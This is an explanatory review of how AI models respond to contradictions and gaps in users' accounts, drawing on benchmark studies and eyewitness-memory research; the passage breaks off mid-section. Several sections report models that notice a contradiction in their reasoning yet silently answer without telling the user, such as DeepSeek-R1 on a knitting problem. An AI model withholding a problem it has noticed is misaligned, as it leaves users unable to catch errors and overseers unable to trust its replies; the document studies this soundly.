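# How AI models should respond to contradictory or incomplete accounts from users

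## Contradictions, gaps and the responses open to a model

People ask AI models for help with personal matters such as a symptom, a dispute with a landlord or a plan to change jobs. These models are large language models, programs that are trained on large amounts of text and write replies to users' messages. A model usually can't examine the patient or call the landlord, so it has to rely on the user's account, which is everything the user tells it about the situation, in one message or many.

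A contradiction is a pair of statements in a user's account that cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. A gap is a missing fact that could change the right answer. Both terms relate to the idea of a decisive fact, one whose value changes what the model should say or do, and most facts in most accounts are not decisive.

In one invented example, a user with a sore back asks, "Can I take ibuprofen? I don't take any regular medicines." A few messages later, the user says, "My blood thinner makes me bruise so easily." Taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the answer depends on whether the user takes one, and the user's two statements conflict on that point.

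Suppose a tenant wants a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit. The tenant writes, "I moved out on 3 March," and later, "The landlord inspected the flat on 10 March, while I was still living there." In many places the deadline for returning a deposit depends on when the tenant left. A letter with both statements would also make it easy for the landlord to reply by pointing out the contradiction.

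### What makes two statements a contradiction

The definition goes back to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) quotes him as saying that the same thing cannot both hold and not hold of the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. The ibuprofen user's account may be consistent if any of these conditions isn't met. They may have taken the blood thinner last winter and still have the bruises. They may have written the first message on behalf of their mother. Or "regular medicines" may mean something narrower to them than it does to a pharmacist.

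Aristotle also distinguished contradictories, of which exactly one is true, from contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. The tenant's two statements are contraries. Both would be wrong if, for example, the move was on 5 March and the inspection came after it. If a model asks only which statement is right, its question leaves out the possibility that neither is.

Strict logic is too narrow for everyday use, though. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, count two sentences as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. Their example is "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally". Both could be true if each sold the other a boat, but few readers would take them that way. They also require both sentences to concern the same event, so different diameters for Pluto's moon and Titan don't contradict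 each other.

Even with a definition, people disagree about what counts as a contradiction. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026), five annotators marked logical contradictions in 36 real and simulated conversations. A typical case is a speaker who says a remote control uses one AA battery and later says it uses two. The annotators' counts agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.21.

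Some statements only appear to contradict each other. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) includes a rubric for checking a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the user in a test and works from a hidden set of facts. The rubric exempts hypotheticals ("imagine I were a chef"), role-play in a story the user has asked for, questions about another person, and opinions, preferences and emotions.

### What makes a missing fact a gap

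Every account omits most details, so a definition of a gap has to pick out the omissions that matter. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a problem as a set of variables, the constraints that link them, the values already known, and a target variable whose value is the answer. The problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values leave more than one possible value for the target. A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values would determine the target, whatever those values turn out to be. The size of the smallest sufficient set, *k*, measures how much information is missing.

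Their illustration is a game of guessing whether a swimming animal is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Telling all four apart takes three facts (gills, eggs, feathers), so *k* is 3. But if the animal is a shark, the question about gills is enough to identify it. The number of questions needed also depends on the answers in the ibuprofen example. If the user takes a blood thinner, that alone is enough for the model to answer "not without asking your doctor". If they don't, the model may still need to know about stomach ulcers, kidney disease and pregnancy.

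The formal definition works where somebody can list the variables in advance, which nobody can do for a real tenancy dispute. Two looser definitions come closer to ordinary use:

- Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, a test built on requests for recommendations, define a necessary premise as one whose absence or falsity changes whether a task is uniquely solvable, verifiable, executable or safe. Safety is a useful addition, since a missing fact can leave the answer looking perfectly clear and still make it dangerous.
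- *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), takes an empirical route. Missing information is "outcome-critical" if agents consistently fail without it. That is easy to measure, but it depends on the agents: a gap they happen to guess correctly drops out of the category.

### Four neighbouring problems

Ambiguous wording has more than one possible meaning. *LHAW* distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have several readings that each allow a complete answer, from underspecified ones, which can't be answered until somebody supplies the missing information. Usage varies, and *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses "underspecified" for both missing components and words with several possible referents. The distinction seems to matter in practice. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it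 was ambiguous, although the estimated benefit of clarification narrowed that difference and sometimes reversed it. Ambiguity can also cause an apparent contradiction. For example, "blood thinner" might mean warfarin or a daily low-dose aspirin that the user has never thought of as a medicine.

A false premise is a statement that conflicts with facts about the world. If the user had written, "Ibuprofen is safe with blood thinners, so how much can I take?", the model could have corrected them from general medical knowledge. It can't use that knowledge to work out whether this user takes a blood thinner. Researchers often study false premises and contradictions together. For example, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts both inaccuracies and contradictions as flaws in a question's premises.

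Conflicting instructions are demands, so a model can reasonably compromise between them. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave models two opposing personas of equal authority, such as "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse", and 30 percent of the replies were compromises between them. Compromising between contradictory claims of fact makes no sense, because a letter that gave a date halfway between the tenant's dates would contain a date that nobody had put forward.

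A correction is a later statement meant to replace an earlier one. If the ibuprofen user had written, "Sorry, I forgot, I do take a blood thinner," the model would know which statement to use. This is harder when a later statement replaces an earlier one without being marked as a correction, which *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls an implicit conflict. In one of its examples, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In another, a user who cycles to work every day later reports a broken leg, which makes the old answer about commuting temporarily out of date even though the user doesn't mention commuting. Such inferences can go too far. In a further example, a user settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot, and the intended conclusion is that they have moved away, though they could just as easily be on holiday.

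### Why accounts conflict or fall short

People are especially poor at remembering dates. *Investigating the effect of recall period on estimates of inpatient out-of-pocket expenditure* (Le, Flores and colleagues, 2020) compared what Vietnamese households told interviewers about hospital stays with the hospital's own records. The households placed 70 percent of the stays they reported in the right month, even though the interviewer gave them landmark dates and they could look at their papers. They also forgot whole stays. Of the 1,228 stays that the hospital had on record for households asked about the past twelve months, 437 had no match in the interviews. Exact days are much harder to recall. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, a researcher who tested their own memory of 24 years recovered the exact date of slightly over 2 percent of events and otherwise worked from anchor points. It is therefore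 ordinary for a tenant to be a week off about the date of a move.

Loose wording is the more likely explanation when people talk about medicines. Griffin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective of older people on which medicines they need to report*, interviewed 16 Australians aged 65 or over. One did not count anything they had chosen to buy over the counter themselves. Another left out injections and patches because they are not tablets. But most did count prescribed medicines and those they took regularly, so loose wording better explains the ibuprofen user's account if the blood thinner is over-the-counter aspirin or an injection than if it is a prescribed daily pill.

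A user's statements can contradict each other even though each was true when the user made it, because the situation changed in between. Contradictions can also arise when a story involves several people and the user passes on someone else's version. For example, 10 March may be the landlord's date, copied from an email. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, and attributed most of them to these two causes, updated information and parties with different views. Their sources were mostly public texts, so the mix may be different in a single person's account.

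Gaps often arise because the user does not know what matters. Takahashi, Aomatsu and colleagues (2018), in *Listen to the outpatient*, asked Japanese medical students about the patients they had interviewed. Outpatients brought up a wedding or their working hours and left out medical details. The students thought inpatients did better because doctors' earlier questions had taught them what to mention.

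People also leave out facts they would rather not mention. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) surveyed 4,510 US adults in two online samples. They found that 81 percent of one sample and 61 percent of the other had at some time avoided telling a clinician at least one of seven relevant things. Between 10 and 16 percent had deliberately left out a medicine. Fear of a lecture was the most common reason. Embarrassment was also common, and "I didn't think it mattered" applied to more than a third of the omissions in one sample and just under a third in the other. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* found that embarrassment was the most common reason for not disclosing abuse, sexual assault, depression or suicidal thoughts, at over 70 percent.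 Both studies were about human clinicians, and people may be more or less open with a machine.

The remaining cause is deliberate falsehood. Levy and colleagues asked about silence, not lying, so their figures do not show how common lying is. Lying is also hard to recognise from the words alone. In *Evaluating Complex Interventions Using Qualitative Longitudinal Research*, a man credited a violence-prevention course with teaching him that jealousy was bad, then said two months later that he had always thought so. His interviewers could not tell whether he had forgotten his earlier view or did not want to admit it.

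### The responses

A model that meets a contradiction or a gap can respond in six ways. It can ask a clarifying question to resolve a contradiction, fill a gap or establish what the user means. It can flag the problem by telling the user that two statements conflict or that a decisive fact is missing, with or without asking a question. It can proceed under a stated assumption, telling the user which interpretation it is using. It can give a conditional answer, with a separate result for each possible value of the decisive fact. It can decline to answer. Or it can use silent resolution, answering on one interpretation without telling the user that there was a choice. The replies below are invented, as is the example they answer.

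| Response | A reply in the ibuprofen example | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Are you taking a blood thinner at the moment? If so, which one?" | Another message to write before any help arrives |
| Flag | "You wrote that you take no regular medicines, but you also mentioned a blood thinner. The answer depends on which is right." | The work of sorting it out, and perhaps a feeling of being accused |
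| Stated assumption | "I'm assuming you take the blood thinner now. If so, don't take ibuprofen unless your doctor agrees." | A wrong answer, if the assumption is wrong and the user skims past it |
| Conditional answer | "If you take a blood thinner now, avoid ibuprofen unless your doctor agrees. If you don't, it is usually fine for a few days, barring ulcers, kidney disease or pregnancy." | A longer reply, and the need to know which half applies |
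| Silent resolution | "Yes, ibuprofen is fine for a sore back. Take it with food." | No effort now, but no chance to catch the mistake |
| Declining to answer | "I can't say whether ibuprofen is safe for you. Please ask a pharmacist." | No answer, and a trip elsewhere to get one |

A model can fail to ask a question its answer depends on (under-asking) or ask one that makes no difference to its answer (over-asking). It can also ask a question too vague to help. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of programming agents, lists "Can you provide more details?" as a failure because it doesn't tell the user which details are missing.

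A model can also combine these responses. Li and colleagues give the example of a library with 50 books, half of them in English, 10 percent in German and the rest in Spanish, but a later sentence puts the German share at 20 percent. One model answers "20 Spanish books" without mentioning the contradiction. Another flags the contradiction, says it will assume the later figure, and arrives at 15. Its reason for preferring the later figure is weak, but the reader can see it and object.

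Researchers classify the responses in different ways. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that search the web and write research reports, uses three categories, "Unaware", "Assume" and "Ask", and found that "Unaware" was the most frequent. That label implies that the model missed the problem, but a reply that never mentions a problem doesn't prove this. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models that recognise an ambiguity when asked about it still rarely raise it themselves. The term "silent resolution" avoids the assumption because it describes only what the user sees.

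Declining is more justified in some settings than in others. *RefusalBench* (2025) requires a model to answer from a supplied passage. One passage describes a toy as safe for toddlers and then as unsafe for children under three, and the correct output is a refusal that gives the contradiction as its reason. No one in that test can say which description is true, but the ibuprofen user can probably clear up the question about the blood thinner in one line.

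## Noticing contradictions and gaps

When a user has mentioned a blood thinner and a model replies, "Yes, ibuprofen is fine for a sore back," the model may have missed the blood thinner, or it may have noticed it and left it out of the reply. These failures probably need different remedies.

Researchers therefore measure both detection (finding a problem when asked to look for one) and disclosure (mentioning a problem unprompted during an ordinary task). In the four studies below that measured both, models detected far more problems than they disclosed. Some of the detection figures overstate the models' ability, though, because the same models also reported problems that weren't there.

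### Detection when somebody asks

Some contradictions take much more reasoning to detect than others. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) described an imaginary map to ten models by giving the distance and direction from place 0 to place 1, then from place 1 to place 2, and so on. These steps contradicted each other. The researchers asked for the direction from one place to another and told the models to answer "INCONSISTENT" if the description contradicted itself. OpenAI's o4-mini did so 99 percent of the time and o1-mini 91 percent, compared with 58 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 15 percent for GPT-4o and 9 percent for Llama 3 8B.

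The weaker models seem to have failed at the geometry, and a model that can't work out where places are has little chance of noticing that their described positions contradict each other. When Lin and colleagues described a consistent map in the same way, GPT-4o got about 72 percent of the relations wrong, while o4-mini got at most about 3 percent wrong.

The test has two weaknesses. It gives no figure for how often models wrongly called a consistent map inconsistent. Its questions may also all concern a single contradictory map, since there are 380 of them, the same as the number of ordered pairs among the 20 places on the researchers' artificial map.

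Noticing the ibuprofen contradiction takes only one inference, that a blood thinner is a regular medicine. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to contradictions of that size. It studied conflicting instructions, such as a request for an email of exactly five sentences and then at least ten. Models were asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, and some instructions had none, to catch false alarms. The F1 score falls when a model misses conflicts and also when it reports conflicts that aren't there. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5 out of 100, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 and GPT-4o 84.9. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 67.1, about what a model would score by answering "yes" every time.

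Models spotted conflicts between two demands of the same kind, such as two lengths, more easily than conflicts between different kinds, such as a required phrase and a required tone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7 on same-kind conflicts and 74.6 on the others. If this holds for facts, the tenant's two dates should be easier to catch than the ibuprofen user's remark about bruising, which mentions a medicine only in passing.

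Noticing an inconsistency in a medical account can also require medical knowledge. In *AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2025) wrote 20 short tests that imitate the way patients talk, four of them about contradictions. In one, a patient reports feeling good but also describes warning signs of oesophageal cancer. Both statements can be true, so they don't strictly contradict each other, and only a reader who recognises the warning signs would see that they don't fit with feeling good.

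Two physicians scored each answer from 0 (best) to 4. The totals for the four contradiction tests, out of a worst possible 16, were 1 for DeepSeek 3.1, 3 for Qwen3-Max, 4 for Gemini 2.5 and 7 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did worst on the cancer case. Four tests are too few to rank models, and the physicians also took points off for long-winded answers, so the scores don't measure only the detection of contradictions.

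### What models mention unprompted

Li and colleagues, whose library puzzle appeared earlier, ran the most direct comparison, because they gave models the same flawed problems with and without an instruction to check for errors. They treat an input *I* as a set of premises *P* and a question *Q*. The input is flawed if *P* contains at least one inconsistency, inaccuracy or contradiction. A valid critique is a passage that identifies a specific flaw and explains it clearly. If *S(I)* is the set of valid critiques of the input and *C(O)* is the set of passages in the model's output, the model shows "premise critique ability" when

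*C(O)* ∩ *S(I)* ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one passage in the output is a valid critique. This is a definition of disclosure. A model that notices a flaw and keeps quiet about it scores the same as one that never noticed.

The study tested 15 models on 1,200 maths problems written to contain flaws. When the models were told to check for flaws, GPT-4o's rate of pointing them out rose from 11 to 57 percent, and o4-mini's rose from 4 to 74 percent. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate without the instruction, 40.5 percent, which rose to 69 percent with it.

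These averages understate how often models mention a plain contradiction, because half of the problems contain a mistake in a worked solution instead. Models did best when one premise directly contradicted another, a case in which DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the contradiction more than 55 percent of the time. They did worse when the conflict was with something the reader had to infer. DeepSeek-V3 also pointed out flaws less often as problems got harder, falling from about 48 percent on the easiest to 29 percent on the hardest.

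He and colleagues looked more closely at what models do with a conflict. They sorted 3,600 replies from six models into four classes:

- The model carries out the instruction without mentioning the conflict, which is silent resolution.
- It points out the conflict and asks the user which demand to follow.
- It points out the conflict, chooses a demand itself and goes on, which combines a flag with a stated assumption.
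- It declines for some unrelated reason.

When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o resolved them without mentioning them in 97.5 percent of replies. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict most often, in 45 percent of replies, asking the user about it in 36 percent and openly choosing a resolution in 9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 was the best in the study at detecting conflicts but usually didn't mention them. More conflicts made the Claude models more likely to mention them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 32 percent with one or two conflicts to 64 percent with five or six. Models were also more likely to follow a demand that came later in the instruction, so the order of a user's statements may affect which one a model adopts when it doesn't mention the conflict.

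Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with their pairs of opposing personas. When asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, models mentioned some tension between them in 96 percent of replies, compared with 50 percent during ordinary tasks. They clearly stated that the personas were incompatible in 33 percent of replies when asked and 7 percent during tasks.

Rates were lowest for ambiguous questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the answer differs for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When the task was simply to answer, models asked a clarifying question about 0.2 to 4.9 percent of the ambiguous questions, depending on the model.

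Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages lowered this rate further, to between 0 and 2.4 percent, even though the passages made their answers more accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 4.9 to 2.4 percent and GPT-4o from 0.5 percent to none. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. A model might likewise be less likely to ask a tenant when they moved out if the tenant has uploaded the whole lease, but the experiment didn't cover users' own documents.

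Their count misses one kind of disclosure, the conditional answer. They recorded refusals, clarifying questions and answers, so a reply that named the actress in each film would count as a plain answer, even though it shows the user that the question is ambiguous.

The table below compares detection with disclosure. The last column shows how often the model, when asked or told to check, reported a problem in an input that had none.

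| Study and model | Asked or told to check | Unprompted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | 57% | 11% | no figure |
| Li and colleagues, o4-mini | 74% | 4% | no figure |
| He and colleagues, GPT-4o, one conflict | 96% | 2% | 40% |
| He and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one conflict | 82% | 18% | 28% |
| Lee and colleagues, five models, any mention | 96% | 50% | no figure |
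| *Knowing but Not Showing*, GPT-4o | 80% | 0.5% | 62% |
| *Knowing but Not Showing*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 2% | 30% |

GPT-4o called 80 percent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called 62 percent of the clear ones ambiguous. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 70 and 68 percent, so it barely distinguished the two kinds of question. The title *Knowing but Not Showing* therefore overstates how well several of these models recognize ambiguity. The evidence for real detection is stronger in the work on conflicting instructions, where the F1 scores already account for false alarms.

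Simply telling a model to look for problems also makes it ask needless questions. When He and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to check for conflicts and ask about them, it went from asking in 1 percent of conflicting cases to asking in 96 percent, but it also asked needless questions about 40 percent of the conflict-free instructions. The other three models they tested this way did so for between 22 and 53 percent.

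### Contradictions and gaps compared

Chen and colleagues compared contradictions with gaps, using more recent models. Their test contains 4,623 requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books, each with one deliberate flaw. The model also sees some of the user's history and details of the items on offer. On average, the 11 models tested mentioned the problem in 63 percent of replies to inconsistent requests, but in only 10 percent of replies to requests that lacked necessary information. Models wrongly reported a problem in 0.55 percent of replies to 400 sound requests, and they reported one in 49 percent of replies to the flawed versions of the same requests.

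Seven of the models also produced readable reasoning before their replies, so the researchers could count how often a model noticed the flaw in a request while reasoning but didn't mention it in the reply. This omission rate was 23 percent for inconsistent requests and 73 percent for requests with missing information. Across all kinds of flaw, it ranged from 20 percent for GPT-5.5 to 31 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

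Those omission rates might suggest that models usually notice gaps and keep quiet about them. The underlying counts don't support that. They make it possible to work out what happened in an average hundred requests of each kind:

| In 100 requests | Inconsistent | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning missed the problem | 7 | 59 |
| The reasoning noticed it, but the reply left it out | 21 | 30 |
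| The reasoning noticed it, and the reply mentioned it | 72 | 11 |

Models had usually noticed a contradiction even when they didn't mention it, but when they didn't mention a gap, they had more often missed it. This makes sense because a contradiction involves two statements that can be compared, while a gap involves information that isn't there. Noticing that the tenant never said which country the flat is in requires knowing that the law on deposits differs between countries and then checking whether the account names one.

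Models were sometimes right not to mention a gap in this test. In more than half of the requests with missing information, the user wanted something suited to their tastes but had too little history for the model to judge those tastes. Many people would be happy with a reasonable guess at a film. Guessing is less acceptable when facts about medicines are missing, but the 10 percent figure may be too pessimistic when a gap is obviously dangerous.

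Irrelevant detail makes models worse at handling flawed requests. After the researchers manually removed background information from 400 requests, keeping the evidence that revealed the flaw, a combined score for detecting the flaw, identifying its cause and responding suitably rose from 0.53 to 0.67 out of 1. Users' accounts of disputes are often full of irrelevant detail, so models may handle long ones poorly.

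Longer reasoning helped models notice flaws in requests only up to a point. When Chen and colleagues divided each model's replies into ten groups by the length of the reasoning, the share that mentioned the flaw rose from 56 percent in the shortest group to 63 percent in the seventh, then fell to 39 percent in the longest. Part of the fall may come from harder requests needing longer reasoning. After the researchers adjusted for the model, the kind of flaw and the length of the request, detection levelled off instead of falling, but the quality of the whole response still declined.

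### Why models stay silent

One possible explanation is that models don't check an account unless asked. The counts above support this for gaps, most of which the models missed in their reasoning, but it explains only a small part of why they didn't mention contradictions in that test.

A model may also detect the conflict but act on an assumption about what the user meant. Li and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek-R1. In a knitting problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which would be 91 yards, but the amount she uses is also given as 182 yards. In its reasoning, the model identified the contradiction, considered a misprint and a bad translation as explanations, and then decided that the fraction was a distractor. Its answer gave a total based on 182 yards and mentioned none of this.

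That approach makes sense in an exam, where somebody has set the question and there is usually one expected answer, but it is a poor way to treat a tenant's account, because nobody planted the second date as a distractor. The example also suggests that much of the effort goes into trying to make the flawed problem solvable. On the easy problems, DeepSeek-R1's output was 2.7 times as long for flawed versions as for sound ones, but it returned to nearly its normal length when the researchers told the model to check for errors.

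Training may also discourage disclosure by rewarding complete, confident answers. Li and colleagues suggest this, as do Su and Cardie, but neither team varied the training, so their experiments can't show it.

A model may also hold information about a problem internally that it can't use in its replies. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Wagner studied questions with false premises using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe recovered much of the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. Classifiers trained on the model's outputs scored only 0.50 to 0.54 on naturally occurring false premises, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

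An online summary, *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), gives further figures from the same work. The probe scored between 0.69 and 0.77, well above chance but far from reliable. When asked directly whether a premise was false, the models performed close to chance. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to check premises in a small trial, it disputed 74 percent of the false ones and 57 percent of the sound ones.

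These results differ from the earlier ones, in which models did much better when asked. The models in this study were small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and may have lacked some of the world knowledge needed to spot a false premise. A probe can also pick up information that plays no part in producing the reply. So the study shows that asking a model doesn't always bring out the information in its internal activity, but it doesn't show that the model was aware of the problem and chose to hide it.

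The experiments can distinguish some of these explanations. If the reasoning is a fair record of how the model reached its answer, researchers can compare it with the reply to see whether the model missed a problem or noticed it and left it out. They can also use inputs without problems to check whether the model detects real problems or tends to report problems regardless. But when a model notices a contradiction and leaves it out, these experiments can't show whether it judged the contradiction unimportant or followed a habit from training. To find out, researchers would need to vary the training, or vary how much the contradiction matters and see whether the model's disclosure changes accordingly.

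### How far this applies to users' accounts

None of these studies tested exactly the situation of the ibuprofen user or the tenant. He et al. and Lee et al. studied conflicting instructions, where a model can follow one demand without asserting anything false. The user can also often see the result. Somebody who asked for ten sentences and got five may notice, but a tenant can't tell from a finished letter that the model chose between two conflicting dates. Their work is good evidence that a model can find a conflict and not mention it, but the exact rates may well be different for conflicting facts.

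Su and Cardie's questions concern what the user means, and a wrong guess about an actress does little harm. These questions are more relevant to gaps than to contradictions. The maths problems do contain conflicting facts, but their format encourages a model to find the one intended answer, which probably makes it less likely to disclose the conflict.

The recommendation requests come closest to ordinary use, but most of the inconsistent ones conflict with the data supplied with them, and only 416 of the 1,867 contradict themselves. A model can check a request against a list of opening hours, but it has no record that shows whether the ibuprofen user takes a blood thinner.

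All of these tests also give the model the whole problem at once, whereas the ibuprofen user's statements are a few messages apart, with other topics in between. Irrelevant detail hurts models' performance, which suggests that they would do worse in a long conversation, but these experiments didn't measure that.

Most of the evidence comes from older models. Five of the studies used GPT-4o, and the newest model in the work on conflicting instructions was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues published in 2026 but tested five small and mid-sized models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Chen and colleagues tested the most recent leading models in any of these studies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all available by May 2026.

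The nine newer models mentioned between 54 and 60 percent of the flaws, while the two Llama 3.1 models, from 2024, mentioned 19 and 23 percent on the same requests. It is reasonable to expect a model as recent as those nine to mention a plain contradiction in a single message more often than not, but usually to say nothing about a missing fact.

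## Judging how much a contradiction discredits an account

When the tenant's two dates conflict, a model could doubt the dates, the rest of the account, or the tenant's honesty. Courts face the same choice when witnesses contradict themselves, and psychologists have tested how well inconsistency predicts mistakes. Their experiments give good reason to doubt the conflicting statements, much weaker reason to doubt the rest of the account, and very little reason to infer a lie.

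### The disputed statements

A small calculation shows how much doubt a contradiction creates. Suppose a model would have given each of the tenant's statements, seen alone, a 90 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that the statements are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the other. The contradiction then rules out what had been the most likely possibility, that both are true.

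| Possibility | Before comparing the statements | Once they can't both be true |
|---|---|---|
| Both are true | 81% | 0% |
| Only the first is true | 9% | 47% |
| Only the second is true | 9% | 47% |
| Neither is true | 1% | 5% |

The last three figures in the middle column add up to 19 percent, and dividing each by that total gives the right-hand column. In general, if two statements each start with a probability *p* of being true, each ends up with *p*/(1 + *p*), which is never more than one half, even if the tenant is very reliable.

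The result changes if one statement has better support. If the tenant copied 3 March from a receipt for the keys (say, 95 percent likely to be right before considering the contradiction) and gave the inspection date from memory (say, 70 percent), the contradiction leaves the first statement with an 85 percent chance of being true and the second with 10 percent. The result also changes when only two answers are possible. The ibuprofen user either takes a blood thinner or doesn't, so two equally credible statements about it have a 50 percent chance each. The statements may also not be independent. A tenant who confused March with April would have both dates wrong, and the possibility of that mistake raises the chance of "neither" above 5 percent.

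Results from real witnesses are close to these figures. *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell, 2009) reviews 19 experiments in which people, mostly students, watched a filmed crime or a live event. Researchers then questioned most of them twice. In one experiment, 95 percent of the answers that witnesses gave both times were correct, compared with 49 percent of their contradictory answers. At most half of the contradictory answers could have been correct, since two answers that contradict each other can't both be right.

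When two statements conflict, how each one came up may help a model decide which to trust. In another of the experiments, witnesses who described the robber in their own words were 97 percent accurate after a few minutes and 94 percent after two weeks. When the interviewer asked for a particular detail, such as the colour of the robber's jacket, accuracy was 70 percent and then 54 percent. One likely reason is that people describing something freely can leave out whatever they are unsure of. If the same holds for users, a date the tenant volunteered deserves more weight than one they gave because the model asked for it.

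### Contradicted, added and dropped details

CREST, a British research centre on security threats, distinguishes three ways an account can change between tellings. A later telling can contradict an earlier one, add details, or leave details out. Psychologists call the adding of details reminiscence. If the ibuprofen user had said nothing about medicines at first and had mentioned the blood thinner later, that would have been an added detail, because it would not have conflicted with any earlier statement.

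Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, measured how accurate each kind of detail is and how accurate detectives expect it to be. They showed 84 German police students a two-minute film of somebody stealing a wallet. The students wrote one account about half an hour later and another after a week, and the researchers checked both against the film. The researchers also had 81 Dutch detectives, with an average of almost 20 years in the police, watch the film and estimate how accurate the students had been. The last column of the table below gives the figures from the experiment with the 49 percent result.

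| Kind of detail | Correct, Krix and colleagues | Detectives' estimate | Correct, experiment in Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given both times | 92% | 55% | 95% |
| Dropped | 86% | 38% | 93% |
| Added | 86% | 29% | 87% |
| Contradicted | 40% | 25% | 49% |

When two accounts contradicted each other, Krix and colleagues checked only the version in the second account, so their 40 percent accuracy figure means the later version was wrong more often than it was right. Some models tend to prefer the later of two statements automatically, and this finding is a reason not to, unless the user has marked the later one as a correction. The figure doesn't show how often the earlier version was right, because both could be wrong.

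The detectives were too pessimistic about everything, but they were most wrong about added details, which they expected to be about as unreliable as contradictions. Almost half of the detectives blamed these additions on outside influences, such as media reports or conversations with other witnesses. That does happen, but every student added details in the second account, and memory research offers a more ordinary explanation: people remember different things when they have different cues. In one experiment that Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell describe, witnesses added about ten details when the questions changed between interviews and about six when the questions stayed the same. The ibuprofen user may have thought of the blood thinner only when the conversation turned to bruises.

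The detectives also expected far too many contradictions. Only 3.4 percent of the details in the second accounts contradicted the first. Detectives who hadn't yet taken a course on interviewing witnesses guessed 19 percent, and those who had taken it guessed 30 percent. Still, the second accounts averaged about 124 details, so even a typical student with no reason to lie made about four contradictions.

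### The rest of the account

Researchers disagree about whether a contradiction is evidence that a person's other statements are inaccurate. Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell think it is weak evidence at best. Across their experiments, the correlation between how often witnesses contradicted themselves and how accurate they were overall was generally between 0 and 0.35 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

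Their explanation is that people take in and remember the parts of an event more or less separately. Brewer, Potter and colleagues (1999), in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, split witnesses' accounts of a bank robbery into five parts, including the robber's appearance, the robber's actions and the objects at the scene. Accuracy on one part didn't predict accuracy on the others. Likewise, a tenant who is wrong about the day they moved could easily be right about the stain on the carpet.

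A less consistent account can be more accurate. In one experiment, people interviewed within 30 minutes of the event were less consistent but more accurate than people interviewed two weeks later.

They also found that the details witnesses gave both times were 94 percent accurate for witnesses who made 12 to 18 inconsistencies and 96 percent accurate for those who made six or fewer. But contradictions made up less than 1 percent of the answers in that experiment, so nearly all of the inconsistencies were added details. The comparison is good evidence that adding details doesn't discredit the rest of an account, but it hardly tests whether contradictions do.

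Krix and colleagues had more contradictions to analyze and found a clearer relationship. Students who contradicted themselves more often were less accurate overall (a correlation of −0.50), partly because contradicted details are themselves usually wrong. When the researchers excluded those details, the correlation with the accuracy of the rest was −0.32. The number of added details had almost no relationship with accuracy (−0.03). Brewer, Potter and colleagues also found that the number of contradictions helped predict overall accuracy, even though accuracy on one part of an account didn't predict accuracy on another.

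In *That's not what you said the first time*, Stanley and Benjamin (2016) found a relationship even without contradictions. In their first experiment, 77 students looked at 60 pictures of simple objects. In the second, 150 students studied 40 real objects on a table. Everyone then spent five minutes typing the names of as many objects as they could remember, and did so again after a short computer game. Some did it a third time.

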